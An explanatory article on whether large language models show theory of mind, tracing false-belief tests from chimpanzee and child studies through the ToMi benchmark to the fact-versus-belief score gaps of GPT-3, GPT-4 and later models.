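# Whether large language models show theory of mind: the gap between fact questions and belief questions

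## Theory of mind, the false-belief test and its control questions

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to predict their behaviour from these. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s, at first in chimpanzees and then mostly in young children. In the usual test, a character in a short story leaves the room, someone moves an object while the character is away, and the experimenter asks where the character will look for it. Since the late 2010s computer scientists have given such tests to AI systems, recently mostly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Language models have often got this question wrong while correctly answering simpler questions about the same story, such as where the object is now. Some researchers conclude that the models lack theory of mind. Others hold that later models have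 it, or that the tests are at fault. Psychologists had already had much of this argument about three-year-olds, who make the same mistake.

### Why the test uses false beliefs

Premack and Woodruff (1978), whose paper on chimpanzees gave the field its name, used "theory of mind" to mean the capacity to ascribe mental states, such as purposes and beliefs, to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict what others will do. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a human actor in a cage who could not reach some bananas, for instance because they hung too high or lay outside the bars. The trainer paused the tape, gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution such as the actor stepping onto a box, and left the room while she chose. She picked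 the solution on 21 of 24 trials.

Sarah may have worked out what the actor wanted and knew, or she may have recognised a familiar kind of scene and picked the step that usually comes next. Premack and Woodruff conceded that this experiment could not settle the matter on its own. In a commentary on their paper, the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out a more general difficulty, which Bloom and German (2000) illustrate in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Someone who knows there is chocolate in a basket, and sees another person looking for food, may expect that person to go to the basket simply because the chocolate is there. They can make this correct prediction without considering the other person's beliefs.

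When a character has a true belief, one that matches the state of the world in the story, "Where does she think it is?" and "Where is it?" have the same answer, so a child can get the belief right by reporting reality. When the character has a false belief, the two answers differ. *True Belief Belies False Belief* (Hedger and Fabricius, 2011) describes Dennett's remedy, which was to ask the subject to predict incorrect behaviour. The subject has to predict that someone will go to the wrong place, which makes sense only if that person has a mistaken belief.

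Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tested children's understanding of false beliefs in a 1983 experiment. In one of their stories, a boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and leaves. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. When Maxi returns, the child has to point to where Maxi will look for the chocolate. PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online catalogue of proposed evolved traits, reproduces Wimmer and Perner's abstract, which gives the results for two such stories. None of the 3–4-year-olds pointed to the original location both times, compared with 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds.

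The same abstract contains an early sign of the gap between fact questions and belief questions later found in language models. When the 4–6-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the chocolate's first location in only about 20% of cases. In the rest, they remembered where it had been when Maxi left but still didn't predict that he would look there.

Wimmer and Perner also tested whether children's correct answers reflected an understanding of Maxi's belief. They continued the story so that Maxi wanted either to deceive a rival about where the chocolate was or to tell a friend the truth. Because Maxi is wrong about where it is, his lie would accidentally send the rival to the chocolate, and his honest answer would send the friend to the wrong place. Children who had understood where Maxi would search also correctly said where he would send the other person 85% of the time, regardless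 of age, which is hard to do without keeping track of what he believes.

### The Sally-Anne story

Two years later Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the task for children with autism, and their version became the standard one. The experimenter acts it out with two dolls, Sally, who has a basket, and Anne, who has a box. Sally leaves the room after putting a marble in the basket, and Anne moves it to the box while she is out. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks three questions.

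The table gives the right answers, both for this story and for a variant in which Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble.

| Question | Sally is away (false belief) | Sally watches (true belief) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: "Where will Sally look for her marble?" | basket | box |
| Reality: "Where is the marble really?" | box | box |
| Memory: "Where was the marble in the beginning?" | basket | basket |

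The reality and memory questions are fact questions, about the state of the world in the story rather than anyone's beliefs about it. They serve as controls, and the left-hand column shows why the test needs both. A child who missed the move, or who always names the first place mentioned, will say "basket" to the belief question and be right by luck, but will get the reality question wrong. Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, therefore treat a correct false-belief answer as meaningful only if the reality answer is correct too. The memory question helps identify children who answer "box" to the belief question because they have forgotten about the basket, not because they misunderstand Sally. The right-hand column illustrates Dennett's point, since the belief answer there is the same as the reality answer.

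Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith tested 20 autistic children (mean age almost 12), 14 children with Down's syndrome (about 11) and 27 preschoolers (about four and a half). They ran the scene twice, the second time moving the marble to the experimenter's pocket so that the child had three places to choose from. Every child answered the reality and memory questions correctly. On the belief question, 23 of the 27 preschoolers (85%) and 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome (86%) were right both times. Sixteen of the 20 autistic children were wrong both times, pointing to where the marble really was.

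The groups differed sharply on the belief question but not on the fact questions. General ability is a poor explanation for this difference, because the autistic children had a higher average mental age than the children with Down's syndrome, who passed. The paper concluded that the autistic children who failed could not attribute beliefs to others.

Young children without any diagnosis show the same split. *Mental files theory of mind*, a later study, tested 129 children with two stories of the Sally-Anne type. They answered 96% of the memory and reality questions correctly, but 27 of them, just over four years old on average, missed the belief question in both stories. Hedger and Fabricius cite a meta-analysis of 178 false-belief studies, which estimates that half of children pass at three years and eight months.

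### What the controls leave open

A child who answers both fact questions correctly but misses the belief question has followed the plot, and may still have some grasp of beliefs. Bloom and German list what else the task requires. The child must realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, hold both locations in mind, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. The child must also avoid answering with the marble's present location, which is the most obvious answer.

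Two other experiments suggest that this last demand matters a good deal. In the "false photograph" task, someone takes a picture of a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the picture shows. Three-year-olds tend to fail, although a photograph has no beliefs. In the "screens" task, the child sees a marble go into a box, and a screen then hides the box and the basket beside it. The experimenter moves another marble from box to basket in a replica set in front of the screen and asks where the marble behind the screen is. Three-year-olds fail this too, though it involves neither a belief nor a picture. Older autistic children pass both tasks but fail the Sally-Anne test. Bloom and German infer that these autistic children have a specific problem with false beliefs, but that this evidence does not show the same for three-year-olds. The two groups give the same answers to Sally-Anne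 questions, but the further tasks show that they may do so for different reasons.

Bloom and German advised treating success on the task as informative and failure as ambiguous. Hedger and Fabricius doubt that success is informative. They argue that many four- and five-year-olds pass without attributing a false belief to Maxi. These children reason that Maxi cannot see the chocolate, so he does not know where it is and will look in the wrong place. With only two cupboards, the wrong place must be the cupboard without the chocolate, which is also the correct answer to the test question.

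This proposal implies, oddly, that a child who reasons by elimination should *fail* true-belief stories. If Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate, then goes out and comes back, he cannot see it through the cupboard door, so the child should again predict that he will go to the empty cupboard. Hedger and Fabricius report three experiments with 108 children in which many four- and five-year-olds did this. In one, 58% of children aged about five and a half passed both a true-belief and a false-belief task, while 25% passed only the false-belief task. In other experiments that added a third, irrelevant location, many five- and six-year-olds who had passed the ordinary test chose that location.

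Perner and a colleague ran a simpler test with three alternatives and concluded that it refuted the hypothesis, but Hedger and Fabricius disagree. The 1985 results are also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because most preschoolers picked the basket even when the marble was in the experimenter's pocket and the empty box was available as another wrong answer. Whoever is right about children, the recommendation to pair a true-belief story with a false-belief story still holds. Someone who reports reality will fail the false-belief story, and someone who expects every absent character to make a mistake will fail the true-belief one, so the pair removes an ambiguity that neither story can remove alone.

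### Beliefs about beliefs

Sally's belief about where the marble is is a first-order belief, a belief about the world. People also have second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about another person's belief. For example, Anne may think that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket. Perner and Wimmer devised the standard story for testing these in 1985. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018), which turned such stories into a test for computer programs, summarises it as follows:

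Mary and John are in the park and see an ice-cream van. The ice-cream man tells them he will stay there until later in the afternoon, and Mary goes home. The man then changes his mind and tells John that he is going to the church. On the way he meets Mary and tells her as well. John does not know about this meeting. Where does John think Mary will go to get ice cream?

The answer is the park, because John wrongly believes that Mary thinks the van is there. This is the only false belief in the story. The van is at the church, and both John and Mary know it, so a first-order question about Mary's belief has the same answer as a question about reality. A child who considers only where Mary thinks the van is will say "the church".

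More complex stories need more control questions. Perner and Wimmer asked whether Mary knew that the van was at the church, because a child who had not noticed that Mary met the ice-cream man would answer "the park" for the wrong reason. In *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment*, a study of autistic children that used the same story, the experimenters asked the second-order question only of children who had passed a memory question and a reality question. Perner and Wimmer found that children could answer the second-order question correctly at six or seven. *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* puts the delay at one to three years after children begin to pass first-order tasks. For children, then, questions about facts are easiest, questions about beliefs about facts are harder, and questions about beliefs about beliefs are hardest.

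### What a language model is

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text from websites, books and other sources. At each point in that text, the training procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the word that actually follows a little more probable. To produce an answer, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats. The original GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had only this training, so when given a story that ended with a question, it simply continued the text.

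Most later models are trained further. Developers usually tune a model to follow instructions by training it on examples of good responses and rewarding responses that people prefer. Since 2024 they have also trained models to reason at length before answering. The model writes out intermediate steps, and training reinforces attempts that end in a correct result, often on mathematics and programming problems. None of this training has to include lessons about other minds, but the training text contains many examples of people acting on mistaken beliefs, as well as many copies of the Sally-Anne story with its answer.

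A language model reads the story instead of watching it acted out with dolls, as a child does. The whole story usually remains in the model's input while it answers, so it can answer the memory question by finding the right sentence. The logic of the three questions still applies. Suppose a model correctly says that the marble was first in the basket and is now in the box, but then says that Sally will look in the box. Many three-year-olds give the same answers, as did most of the autistic children in the 1985 study, perhaps for quite different reasons. A model trained on text could make the mistake for yet another reason, which leaves open what the mistake shows about whether it has a theory of mind.

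## How to write fact and belief questions about the same story

To answer the reality question about the Sally-Anne story, where the marble really is, a program only needs to find the last place the story mentions for the marble, which is the box. It can ignore who was in the room. To answer the belief question, where Sally will look, the program has to find when she left, work out where the marble was then, and ignore the later sentence about the box, even though that sentence is true. If Sally stayed and watched, the program has to use that sentence, because the answer depends on what she saw.

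A high score on fact questions shows that a program can find an object's location in a story, but not whether it can reason about minds. The memory question doesn't test this either, because its answer is usually the first place mentioned. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested such simple rules on ToMi, a widely used set of computer-generated stories. Naming the last container in the story answered all the reality questions correctly, and naming the first answered 98% of the memory questions.

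Fact questions are still worth asking, because they help to explain the answers to the belief question.

### Reading the two answers together

The table covers a false-belief story with two containers, in which a program answers one reality question and one belief question.

| | Belief answer right | Belief answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reality answer right** | The program gave different answers for where the object is and where the character will look. It may have worked out what the character saw, or used a shortcut that fits this kind of story. | The program found the object's location, so a failure to follow the plot is an unlikely explanation. Either it did not work out the belief, or it did and still answered with the real location. |
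| **Reality answer wrong** | The belief answer is not evidence of reasoning about beliefs. A program that always names the first container would give the same two answers. | The program probably did not follow the story or the questions. The result does not show whether it can reason about beliefs. |

A program that guesses will land in each of the four cells a quarter of the time, so a single story proves very little. Over many stories, guessing gives about 50% on the belief question. A score far below 50% means that something is biasing the program towards the wrong answer, which with two containers is the object's real location.

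Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, test second-order beliefs with items in which Ben thinks a cup is blue and Anna knows it is actually red. The model completes a sentence about what Anna thinks Ben thinks. A small, three-billion-parameter model was right only 28% of the time because it tended to give the true colour. The same model scored 94% on a variant that mentioned only one colour, since it could copy that colour. A test with only one-colour items would have made the model look competent. Steele and colleagues also randomised the order of the clauses in their main tests so that a model could not pass by repeating the last colour it read.

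A model can also score well on belief questions but poorly on fact questions. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 answered 83.3% of the belief questions in a ToMi sample correctly but only 65.8% of the fact questions. Some of its correct belief answers may have come from a tendency to name the object's earlier location, which the belief score alone cannot rule out.

### The first computer-generated stories

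Researchers wrote such tests for computers before large language models existed. They took the format from bAbI, a set of toy tasks from Facebook researchers in which a program reads a few short sentences and answers a question such as "Where is Mary?" A simple generator writes thousands of these stories. Researchers train a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting internal numbers) on some of the stories and test it on others.

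In *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?*, Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths (2017) wrote false-belief stories in this format and gave them to a memory network, which had already solved most of the bAbI tasks. A memory network stores each sentence as a list of numbers, scores how well each one matches the question, and builds its answer mainly from the best matches. No part of this procedure is specific to characters or what they have seen.

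Some of the training stories stated the character's belief. For example, Sally believes the milk is in the pantry, she leaves, Anne moves the milk to the fridge, and Sally comes back. The question is where Sally searched. The test stories described only what people did, not what they believed. After training on stories with stated beliefs, the network passed the false-belief test but failed the true-belief test.

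Grant and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to look for the sentence containing both "Sally" and a container. In the false-belief test, Sally places the milk in the pantry, so this shortcut gives "pantry", the right answer. In the true-belief test, she also places the milk in the pantry but then sees Anne move it to the fridge, so the shortcut's answer, "pantry", is wrong. Even when the training stories had exactly the same form as the test stories, the network's median accuracy was only about 55% on both tests.

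Grant and colleagues then gave the network a separate memory for each character, holding only the sentences that character had witnessed. After training on all the kinds of story, this version was nearly perfect on both tests. However, the researchers had specified who witnessed each sentence, and working that out is the main thing a belief question is supposed to test. The network mostly had to look up the object's location in the right memory.

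Their test asked one question per story and had no fact questions. Nematzadeh and colleagues added these, along with a second-order story, to make three story types. Each begins with Anne and Sally in the kitchen and the milk in the fridge:

- **True belief:** Anne moves the milk to the pantry while Sally is there.
- **False belief:** Sally leaves, and then Anne moves the milk to the pantry.
- **Second-order false belief:** Sally leaves, Anne moves the milk to the pantry and leaves too, and then Sally comes back. All containers in these stories are transparent, so Sally immediately sees where the milk is. Anne does not know that Sally has seen it.

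These are the correct answers:

| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: "Where was the milk at the beginning?" | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Reality: "Where is the milk really?" | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| First-order: "Where will Sally look for the milk?" | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Second-order: "Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk?" | pantry | fridge | fridge |

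The answers to the two fact questions are the same in every column, so a program can get them all right without distinguishing between the types of story. The belief answers change with the type, but not very much. If the three types are equally common, a program that always gives the milk's real location will get two thirds of the first-order questions right. An average of 67% on those questions is therefore above chance but may involve no reasoning about beliefs.

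Nematzadeh and colleagues tested four networks on an easy version, with one story at a time, and a harder version that strung several stories together before asking a question. The best run of each network answered every question correctly on the easy version. On the harder one they scored between 82% and 94%, and none met the researchers' standard of more than 95% across all the tasks.

Two experiments suggest that even the good scores did not reflect much understanding. When the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences at random into the harder test, the best network's score fell from 94.3% to 76.8%. When they cut the memory network's storage from 50 sentences to 10, its accuracy on first-order questions in false-belief stories rose from 5.1% to 97.5%. This gain had nothing to do with beliefs. With so little storage, the network could hold at most two complete stories, which made the harder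 test almost the same as the easy one.

### Solving the stories without the characters

Le and colleagues noticed that each type of story always followed the same sequence of events. They wrote a short program that ignores the characters' names and chooses its answer from the order of a few words:

- If the question contains "beginning", give the first place mentioned for the object.
- If it contains "really", give the last place mentioned.
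- If it contains "look", which marks a first-order question, give the last place mentioned before the *last* "exited".
- If it contains "think", which marks a second-order question, give the last place mentioned before the *first* "exited".

If nobody exits after the sentence that introduces the object's location, the program answers both kinds of belief question with the last place mentioned.

In the second-order false-belief story, Sally exits before the move and Anne exits after it. The last place mentioned before the last "exited" (Anne's) is the pantry, which is the right answer to the first-order question because Sally has come back and seen the milk there. The place mentioned before the first "exited" (Sally's) is the fridge, which is the right answer to the second-order question. The rules produce both correct answers without checking who went out, who came back or who saw the milk.

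These rules scored 100% on both versions of the test, so a perfect score cannot show that a program reasons about beliefs. Le and colleagues proposed that, at a minimum, it should be impossible to solve such tests without using some information about the other character.

A program can meet this modest standard by keeping fairly simple records. The survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such system, Arodi and Cheung's Textual Time Travel, which saves a snapshot of its memory after each step of the story and answers from the snapshot for the relevant step. Its designers built in the assumptions that characters know only about things in their present location and that they take their latest information to be correct. People can reasonably disagree about whether this counts as theory of mind, but unlike the word-order rules, the method depends on where each character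 was.

### How ToMi blocks the word-order rules

Le and colleagues made a new dataset, ToMi, to remove these patterns. The older generator had a separate template for each type of story, so, for example, a story without the word "exited" always involved a true belief. ToMi uses a single random generator for every type. According to Le and colleagues' *Supplemental material*, the generator shuffles the order in which characters leave, return and move the object, so someone may leave after the move as well as before it. It tracks each character's beliefs as it writes the story and uses them to classify the story by type. It then discards surplus stories until it has the same number of each type.

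The generator also adds distractors, details that don't affect the answer. A third character may come and go, someone may say they dislike a room or a fruit, or a character who has left may go to a different room instead of coming back. The questions can also be about either of the two main characters, whereas the older first-order questions were always about the same one.

In one ToMi story, Carter and Abigail are on the porch, where a potato is in a green suitcase. After Abigail leaves for the hall, Carter moves the potato to a green envelope. A third character, Oliver, dislikes the kitchen and later enters the hall, but neither detail affects the answers to the fact and belief questions.

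The rule gives the wrong answer to "Where will Carter look for the potato?" Because the question contains "look", the rule finds the last "exited", which is Abigail's, and returns the last place mentioned before it, the green suitcase. But Carter moved the potato to the green envelope himself, so he will look there. The rule would answer the same question about Abigail correctly, but only because the last exit happens to be hers.

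ToMi's other main change was to ask all six of its questions about every story: a reality question, a memory question, a first-order question about each main character, and a second-order question about each one's view of the other. In the older datasets each story came with only one question, so nobody could check whether a program that answered the belief question correctly also knew where the object was. Separate averages don't show this, because a program that gets 80% of reality questions and 80% of belief questions right could get both right in anywhere from 60% to 80% of stories.

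Le and colleagues therefore introduced joint accuracy, the share of stories for which a program answers every question correctly:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_J(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\ \prod_{q \in Q_s} \mathbf{1}(\hat{a}_q = a_q)$$

Here *S* is the set of stories and *Q*ₛ is the set of questions about story *s*. For each question, *a* is the correct answer and *â* is the program's answer. The term **1**(…) equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. A story's score is the product of these terms, so it is 1 if every answer is right and 0 otherwise.

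The potato story shows how much stricter joint accuracy is. The word-order rules correctly answer the memory question, the reality question and the question about where Abigail will look. They also get both second-order questions right, since Abigail and Carter each expect the other to look in the suitcase. The rules therefore score five out of six, or 83%, but their joint accuracy is zero. Across all of ToMi, they averaged 77.5%, with a joint accuracy of 36.5%.

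### What the networks of 2019 scored

Le and colleagues trained the memory network, the relation network and the entity network on ToMi. The relation network compares the sentences of a story in pairs. The entity network keeps a record of the people and objects in the story and updates it with each sentence. The table gives each network's accuracy in per cent.

| Questions | Memory network | Relation network | Entity network |
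|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 98.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Reality | 93.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| First-order, no false belief | 85.5 | 96.4 | 94.3 |
| First-order, false belief | 12.6 | 10.4 | 55.0 |
| Second-order, no false belief | 82.7 | 95.4 | 85.1 |
| Second-order, false belief | 17.3 | 17.8 | 36.6 |
| Average over all questions | 77.2 | 86.0 | 90.6 |
| Joint accuracy | 44.3 | 57.4 | 66.8 |

The memory network scored 12.6% on first-order questions that involved a false belief, 81 percentage points below its score on reality questions. Across all first-order questions, it scored 70.7%, which makes the fact-belief gap look moderate, at 23 points.

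The overall figure obscures this because only about a fifth of the first-order questions involved false beliefs, judging from the memory network's scores. A program that always answered with the object's real location would have scored about 80% on those first-order questions, higher than the memory network's 70.7%. The size of a fact-belief gap depends heavily on the share of true-belief questions in the average, so a score that combines them with false-belief questions is hard to interpret.

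In the potato story, "green suitcase" is the right answer both to where the potato was in the beginning and to where Abigail will look. The memory network nearly always got the first kind of question right and the second kind wrong, so its errors on the second kind didn't come from losing the old location. Most of the 4–6-year-olds who failed Wimmer and Perner's test showed the same pattern.

The entity network did best, which Le and colleagues attribute to its explicit record of the state of the world. But it scored only 55% on first-order false beliefs, close to the 50% expected from choosing at random between the two locations. Its average accuracy was 90.6%, but its joint accuracy was 66.8%, meaning that it made at least one mistake in a third of the stories. If its mistakes had been independent across questions, its joint accuracy would have been only about 55%, so they must have been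 concentrated in some of the stories, presumably those with false beliefs.

The word-order rules are a useful baseline. Following them gives all six correct answers in 36.5% of stories, while random guessing between two locations would do so in fewer than 2%. The memory network's score of 44.3% is not far above that of the rules.

Le and colleagues found the opposite gap on the older dataset. In the harder version, the memory network answered 98.6% of first-order belief questions correctly but only 71.9% of memory questions. The stories were so long that the first mention of the object could fall outside the network's storage. A program can therefore do better on beliefs than on facts because of its design, without any special ability to understand minds.

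### Shortcuts that remain in ToMi

Le and colleagues described solving ToMi as only a prerequisite for a full theory of mind, because its stories are artificial and their language is very simple. Later audits found that the dataset is easier than its design suggests, and its answer key contains some errors.

One problem is that researchers often report a single average that includes the fact questions. Zhong and colleagues report 75% overall accuracy for their two rules for memory and reality questions. Fact questions are only a third of the full dataset, so this figure presumably includes belief questions that the same rules happen to get right. In tests by Chung and colleagues, Jev, a model that chooses between given answers, scored 69.7% on their ToMi sample but exactly 50% on the sample's belief questions. Across nine tests, Jev scored higher than GPT-3.5 with the fact questions included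 and lower without them.

The second-order questions have a different weakness, which is that some can be answered from one character's own belief. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, examined all 1,998 of them in ToMi's test set to identify which event in the story determines each layer of belief. The potato story allows both kinds of second-order question. To say where Carter thinks Abigail will look, a program has to distinguish Carter's knowledge of where he moved the potato from his knowledge that Abigail saw it in the suitcase. To say where Abigail thinks Carter will look, it needs only Abigail's own belief that the potato is still in the suitcase, where she last saw it.

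You et al. found that only 36.2% of the second-order questions depend on two separate events, as the one about Carter's view of Abigail does. A program can answer the rest correctly by ignoring the second character and working out only what the first one believes. A good score on ToMi's second-order questions can therefore come largely from first-order reasoning.

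## How to score a model, and what GPT-3 and its successors scored

Le and colleagues trained their networks on thousands of ToMi stories before testing them. A large language model usually gets the same questions with no such training, or with only a few solved examples in its input. Researchers mostly use one of two methods to mark its output right or wrong, and the choice can change the score a good deal.

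### Probability scoring and lettered options

Probability scoring uses the probabilities that a language model computes for possible continuations of a text. The researcher enters the story and the question, and then compares the probabilities of the candidate answers. The most probable one counts as the model's answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a_i}\; p_{\mathrm{LM}}(a_i \mid c, q, C_k)$$

Here *c* is the story, *q* is the question, *C*ₖ is the set of *k* solved examples that come before them, and *a*ᵢ is a candidate answer. If a model gives "basket" a probability of 4% and "box" 3% after the question about Sally, its answer is "basket", even though it would most likely have written something else if allowed to continue freely.

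This method suits a model like the original GPT-3, which learned only to continue text and may not follow instructions. A common word could get the highest probability whatever the story says, but researchers can correct for this by dividing each answer's probability by its probability without the story. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) tried this correction in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, the study that made the gap between fact and belief questions well known, and found that it made very little difference.

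With lettered options, the researcher labels the candidate answers A and B and asks the model to reply with a letter. This works even when a company doesn't let outsiders see the probabilities, as with GPT-4. However, the model has to handle the format as well as answer the question. On a three-option test of social understanding, GPT-3 scored 45% with probability scoring but no better than chance with letters.

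Many recent studies also let the model write out its reasoning before it answers, so it can lose marks for an unusable reply as well as a wrong one. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) reports that Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B scored 6.2% on ToMi, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 54.5%. Guessing between two places would score about 50%, so most of the larger model's replies were probably unusable.

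### GPT-3 on ToMi

Sap and colleagues generated new stories with ToMi's code, discarded questions whose supplied answers were wrong, and sampled 1,861 questions. Each had two possible answers, the object's original location and its final one.

| Question | Number | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 278 | original location |
| Reality | 241 | final location |
| First-order, true belief | 389 | final location |
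| Second-order, true belief | 389 | final location |
| First-order, false belief | 231 | original location |
| Second-order, false belief | 333 | original location |

There were 519 fact questions and 1,342 belief questions. The researchers tested three sizes of GPT-3, called Ada, Curie and Davinci from smallest to largest. They used few-shot prompting, with 2, 4, 8, 16 or 24 solved examples before each question. The examples were always the same type as the question, so a first-order belief question followed other first-order belief questions. For belief questions, half the examples involved true beliefs and half false ones.

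Davinci answered 90–100% of the fact questions correctly, depending on the number of examples, but only 55–60% of the belief questions. The gap was therefore at least 30 percentage points.

The two smaller models, Ada and Curie, never scored above 55% on belief questions, and Davinci, the largest, scored only about five points higher. Curie and Davinci were nearly perfect on the fact questions, but Ada had trouble with both kinds. Because Ada often couldn't say where the object was, its wrong answers to belief questions are weak evidence about whether it can track beliefs.

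Giving more than four examples didn't substantially improve belief accuracy either. Davinci did better on first-order than on second-order questions when given 2 to 16 examples, and a smaller difference remained with 24.

The solved examples may have widened the gap. The answer to every solved reality question is the final location, and the answer to every solved memory question is the original one, so a model can get the next fact question right by continuing the pattern. The solved belief questions have no such pattern, because half of the answers are original locations and half are final ones. To benefit from them, the model has to pick up that the answer depends on whether the character saw the move.

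### What a score of 60% means

A score of 60% sounds like a modest pass, but guessing alone gives 50% when there are two options. If a model knows a share *s* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = s + \frac{1-s}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1.$$

A model that could answer 20% of the questions correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 60%, and one that could answer 10% would score about 55%. Correcting for guessing in the same way turns scores of 90–100% on the fact questions into 80–100%, which widens the gap between fact and belief questions.

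GPT-3 could also have scored almost as high without guessing, by always naming the final location. That is the right answer to every true-belief question and to no false-belief question. By a calculation from the paper's counts, this rule would have scored 778 out of 1,342, or 58%. With this many questions, luck can easily move a score by a point or two, and Davinci's 60% was the best result from more than a dozen combinations of model size and number of examples. Its score is therefore hardly distinguishable from that of this rule, which uses no information about the characters.

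Davinci did tend to choose the object's final location. Sap and colleagues found that, on belief questions, it did so more often at first as they added examples, and then less often. Its accuracy on true-belief questions peaked at four examples, while its accuracy on false-belief questions dipped. The researchers attribute this to recency bias, a tendency of language models to favour what the text mentioned last. In one story, James leaves the playroom, and Jackson then moves some beans from a treasure chest to the pantry. GPT-3 answered that James would look for them in the pantry.

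Recency bias does not explain all the errors, though. A program that always followed the last-location rule would get every true-belief question right, and Davinci did not. With more than eight examples, it did about equally badly on true and false beliefs.

So GPT-3 also had difficulty with true beliefs. When a character has watched the object move, the answer to the belief question is the object's real location. Davinci could nearly always give that location when asked for it directly, but often failed to give it when asked where the character would look. Three-year-olds' mistakes on the Sally-Anne test are often explained as a bias toward the object's real location. That bias can't explain Davinci's errors here, because the real location was the right answer and the model chose the other one.

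Later models have shown recency bias too. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o mini and several Llama models, on stories in which characters' beliefs change. On average, the models correctly answered 67.5% of the questions about whether a belief had changed, but only 44.7% of the false-belief questions. They could often infer the newest belief but had trouble recovering an earlier one.

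### SocialIQa, a broader test

Sap and colleagues also used SocialIQa, a set of questions about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. Their version had 1,954 questions with three options each. Davinci's best score, reached with 35 solved examples, was 55%. That is more than 30 points below people's score, and it falls to about a third after a correction for guessing. PaLM, a larger model from Google, reached 73%, which suggests that size may help more on this test than the three GPT-3 models alone indicate.

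GPT-3 Davinci scored 5–15 points higher on questions about the main character of a situation than on questions about anyone else. In one example, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracey's children, and the question asks what Tracey will want to do next. The right answer is to let Aubrey know that she appreciates it. GPT-3 chose "save up for a vacation", which is a sensible guess about what Aubrey will want to do. This kind of mistake doesn't involve false beliefs or moving objects, so the weakness was not limited to ToMi's artificial stories.

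### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In March 2023, Sap and colleagues added results for four newer OpenAI models. Two were versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, and one of these was trained with rewards for responses that people preferred. The others were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version for chat. Each model answered 400 randomly chosen questions from each dataset, this time without solved examples.

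On SocialIQa, GPT-4 scored 79%, within ten points of people. On ToMi, the original GPT-3 scored close to chance overall, and the two tuned versions of GPT-3.5 scored 17 and 19 points higher. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did not improve substantially on those tuned versions. All the gains came from the fact questions. On belief questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest, at 60%, and GPT-4 scored 59%.

These belief scores are almost the same as Davinci's in 2022 and no easier to distinguish from the last-location rule's 58%. If the sample of 400 had the same mix of questions as the full set, it contained only about 290 belief questions, so a difference of one or two points is too small to be meaningful.

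The results also show how much the original GPT-3 depended on solved examples. Since the newer models gained only on fact questions, GPT-3 must have been getting many of those wrong without examples. Its 2022 gap between fact and belief questions appeared only when it was given examples. The newer models could say where the object was without them, so their gap is harder to attribute to the examples.

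### Necessary but not sufficient

Sap and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 lacked this kind of social intelligence. In 2023 they concluded that it was not clear that the newer models had acquired a theory of mind. They suspected that the kind of text the models learn from was partly responsible.

They regard the abilities tested by ToMi and SocialIQa as necessary for theory of mind but not sufficient, because a model could pass the tests some other way, for instance by working out the rules that generate the stories. They argue that this makes their negative result stronger, because GPT-3 did badly even with such shortcuts available.

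This reverses Bloom and German's advice to treat children's success as informative and their failure as ambiguous. The two positions are less opposed than they look. Bloom and German worried that three-year-olds fail because the task makes other demands, such as remembering both locations. GPT-3's fact scores rule out the simplest of these explanations, that it could not find the two places in the story, but they do not rule out every other demand. Its errors on true-belief questions suggest that false beliefs were not the only difficulty. GPT-3 could not reliably answer questions about what characters think, but it is less clear which part of the task caused its errors.

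### Scores by question type since 2025

In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested four later models on 1,000 questions from a corrected version of ToMi. The table shows the models' accuracy on each question type, in per cent. The last column is calculated as fact accuracy minus the average of the two belief scores.

| Model | Memory and reality | First-order belief | Second-order belief | Fact-belief gap |
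|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 80.3 | 62.3 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 100 | 75.0 | 54.8 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 73.8 | 56.3 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 42 |

None of the models missed a fact question. Most had clearly improved on first-order beliefs, but their second-order scores were close to GPT-3's. The gap was therefore about as wide as in 2022, though second-order questions now accounted for more of it for three of the four models.

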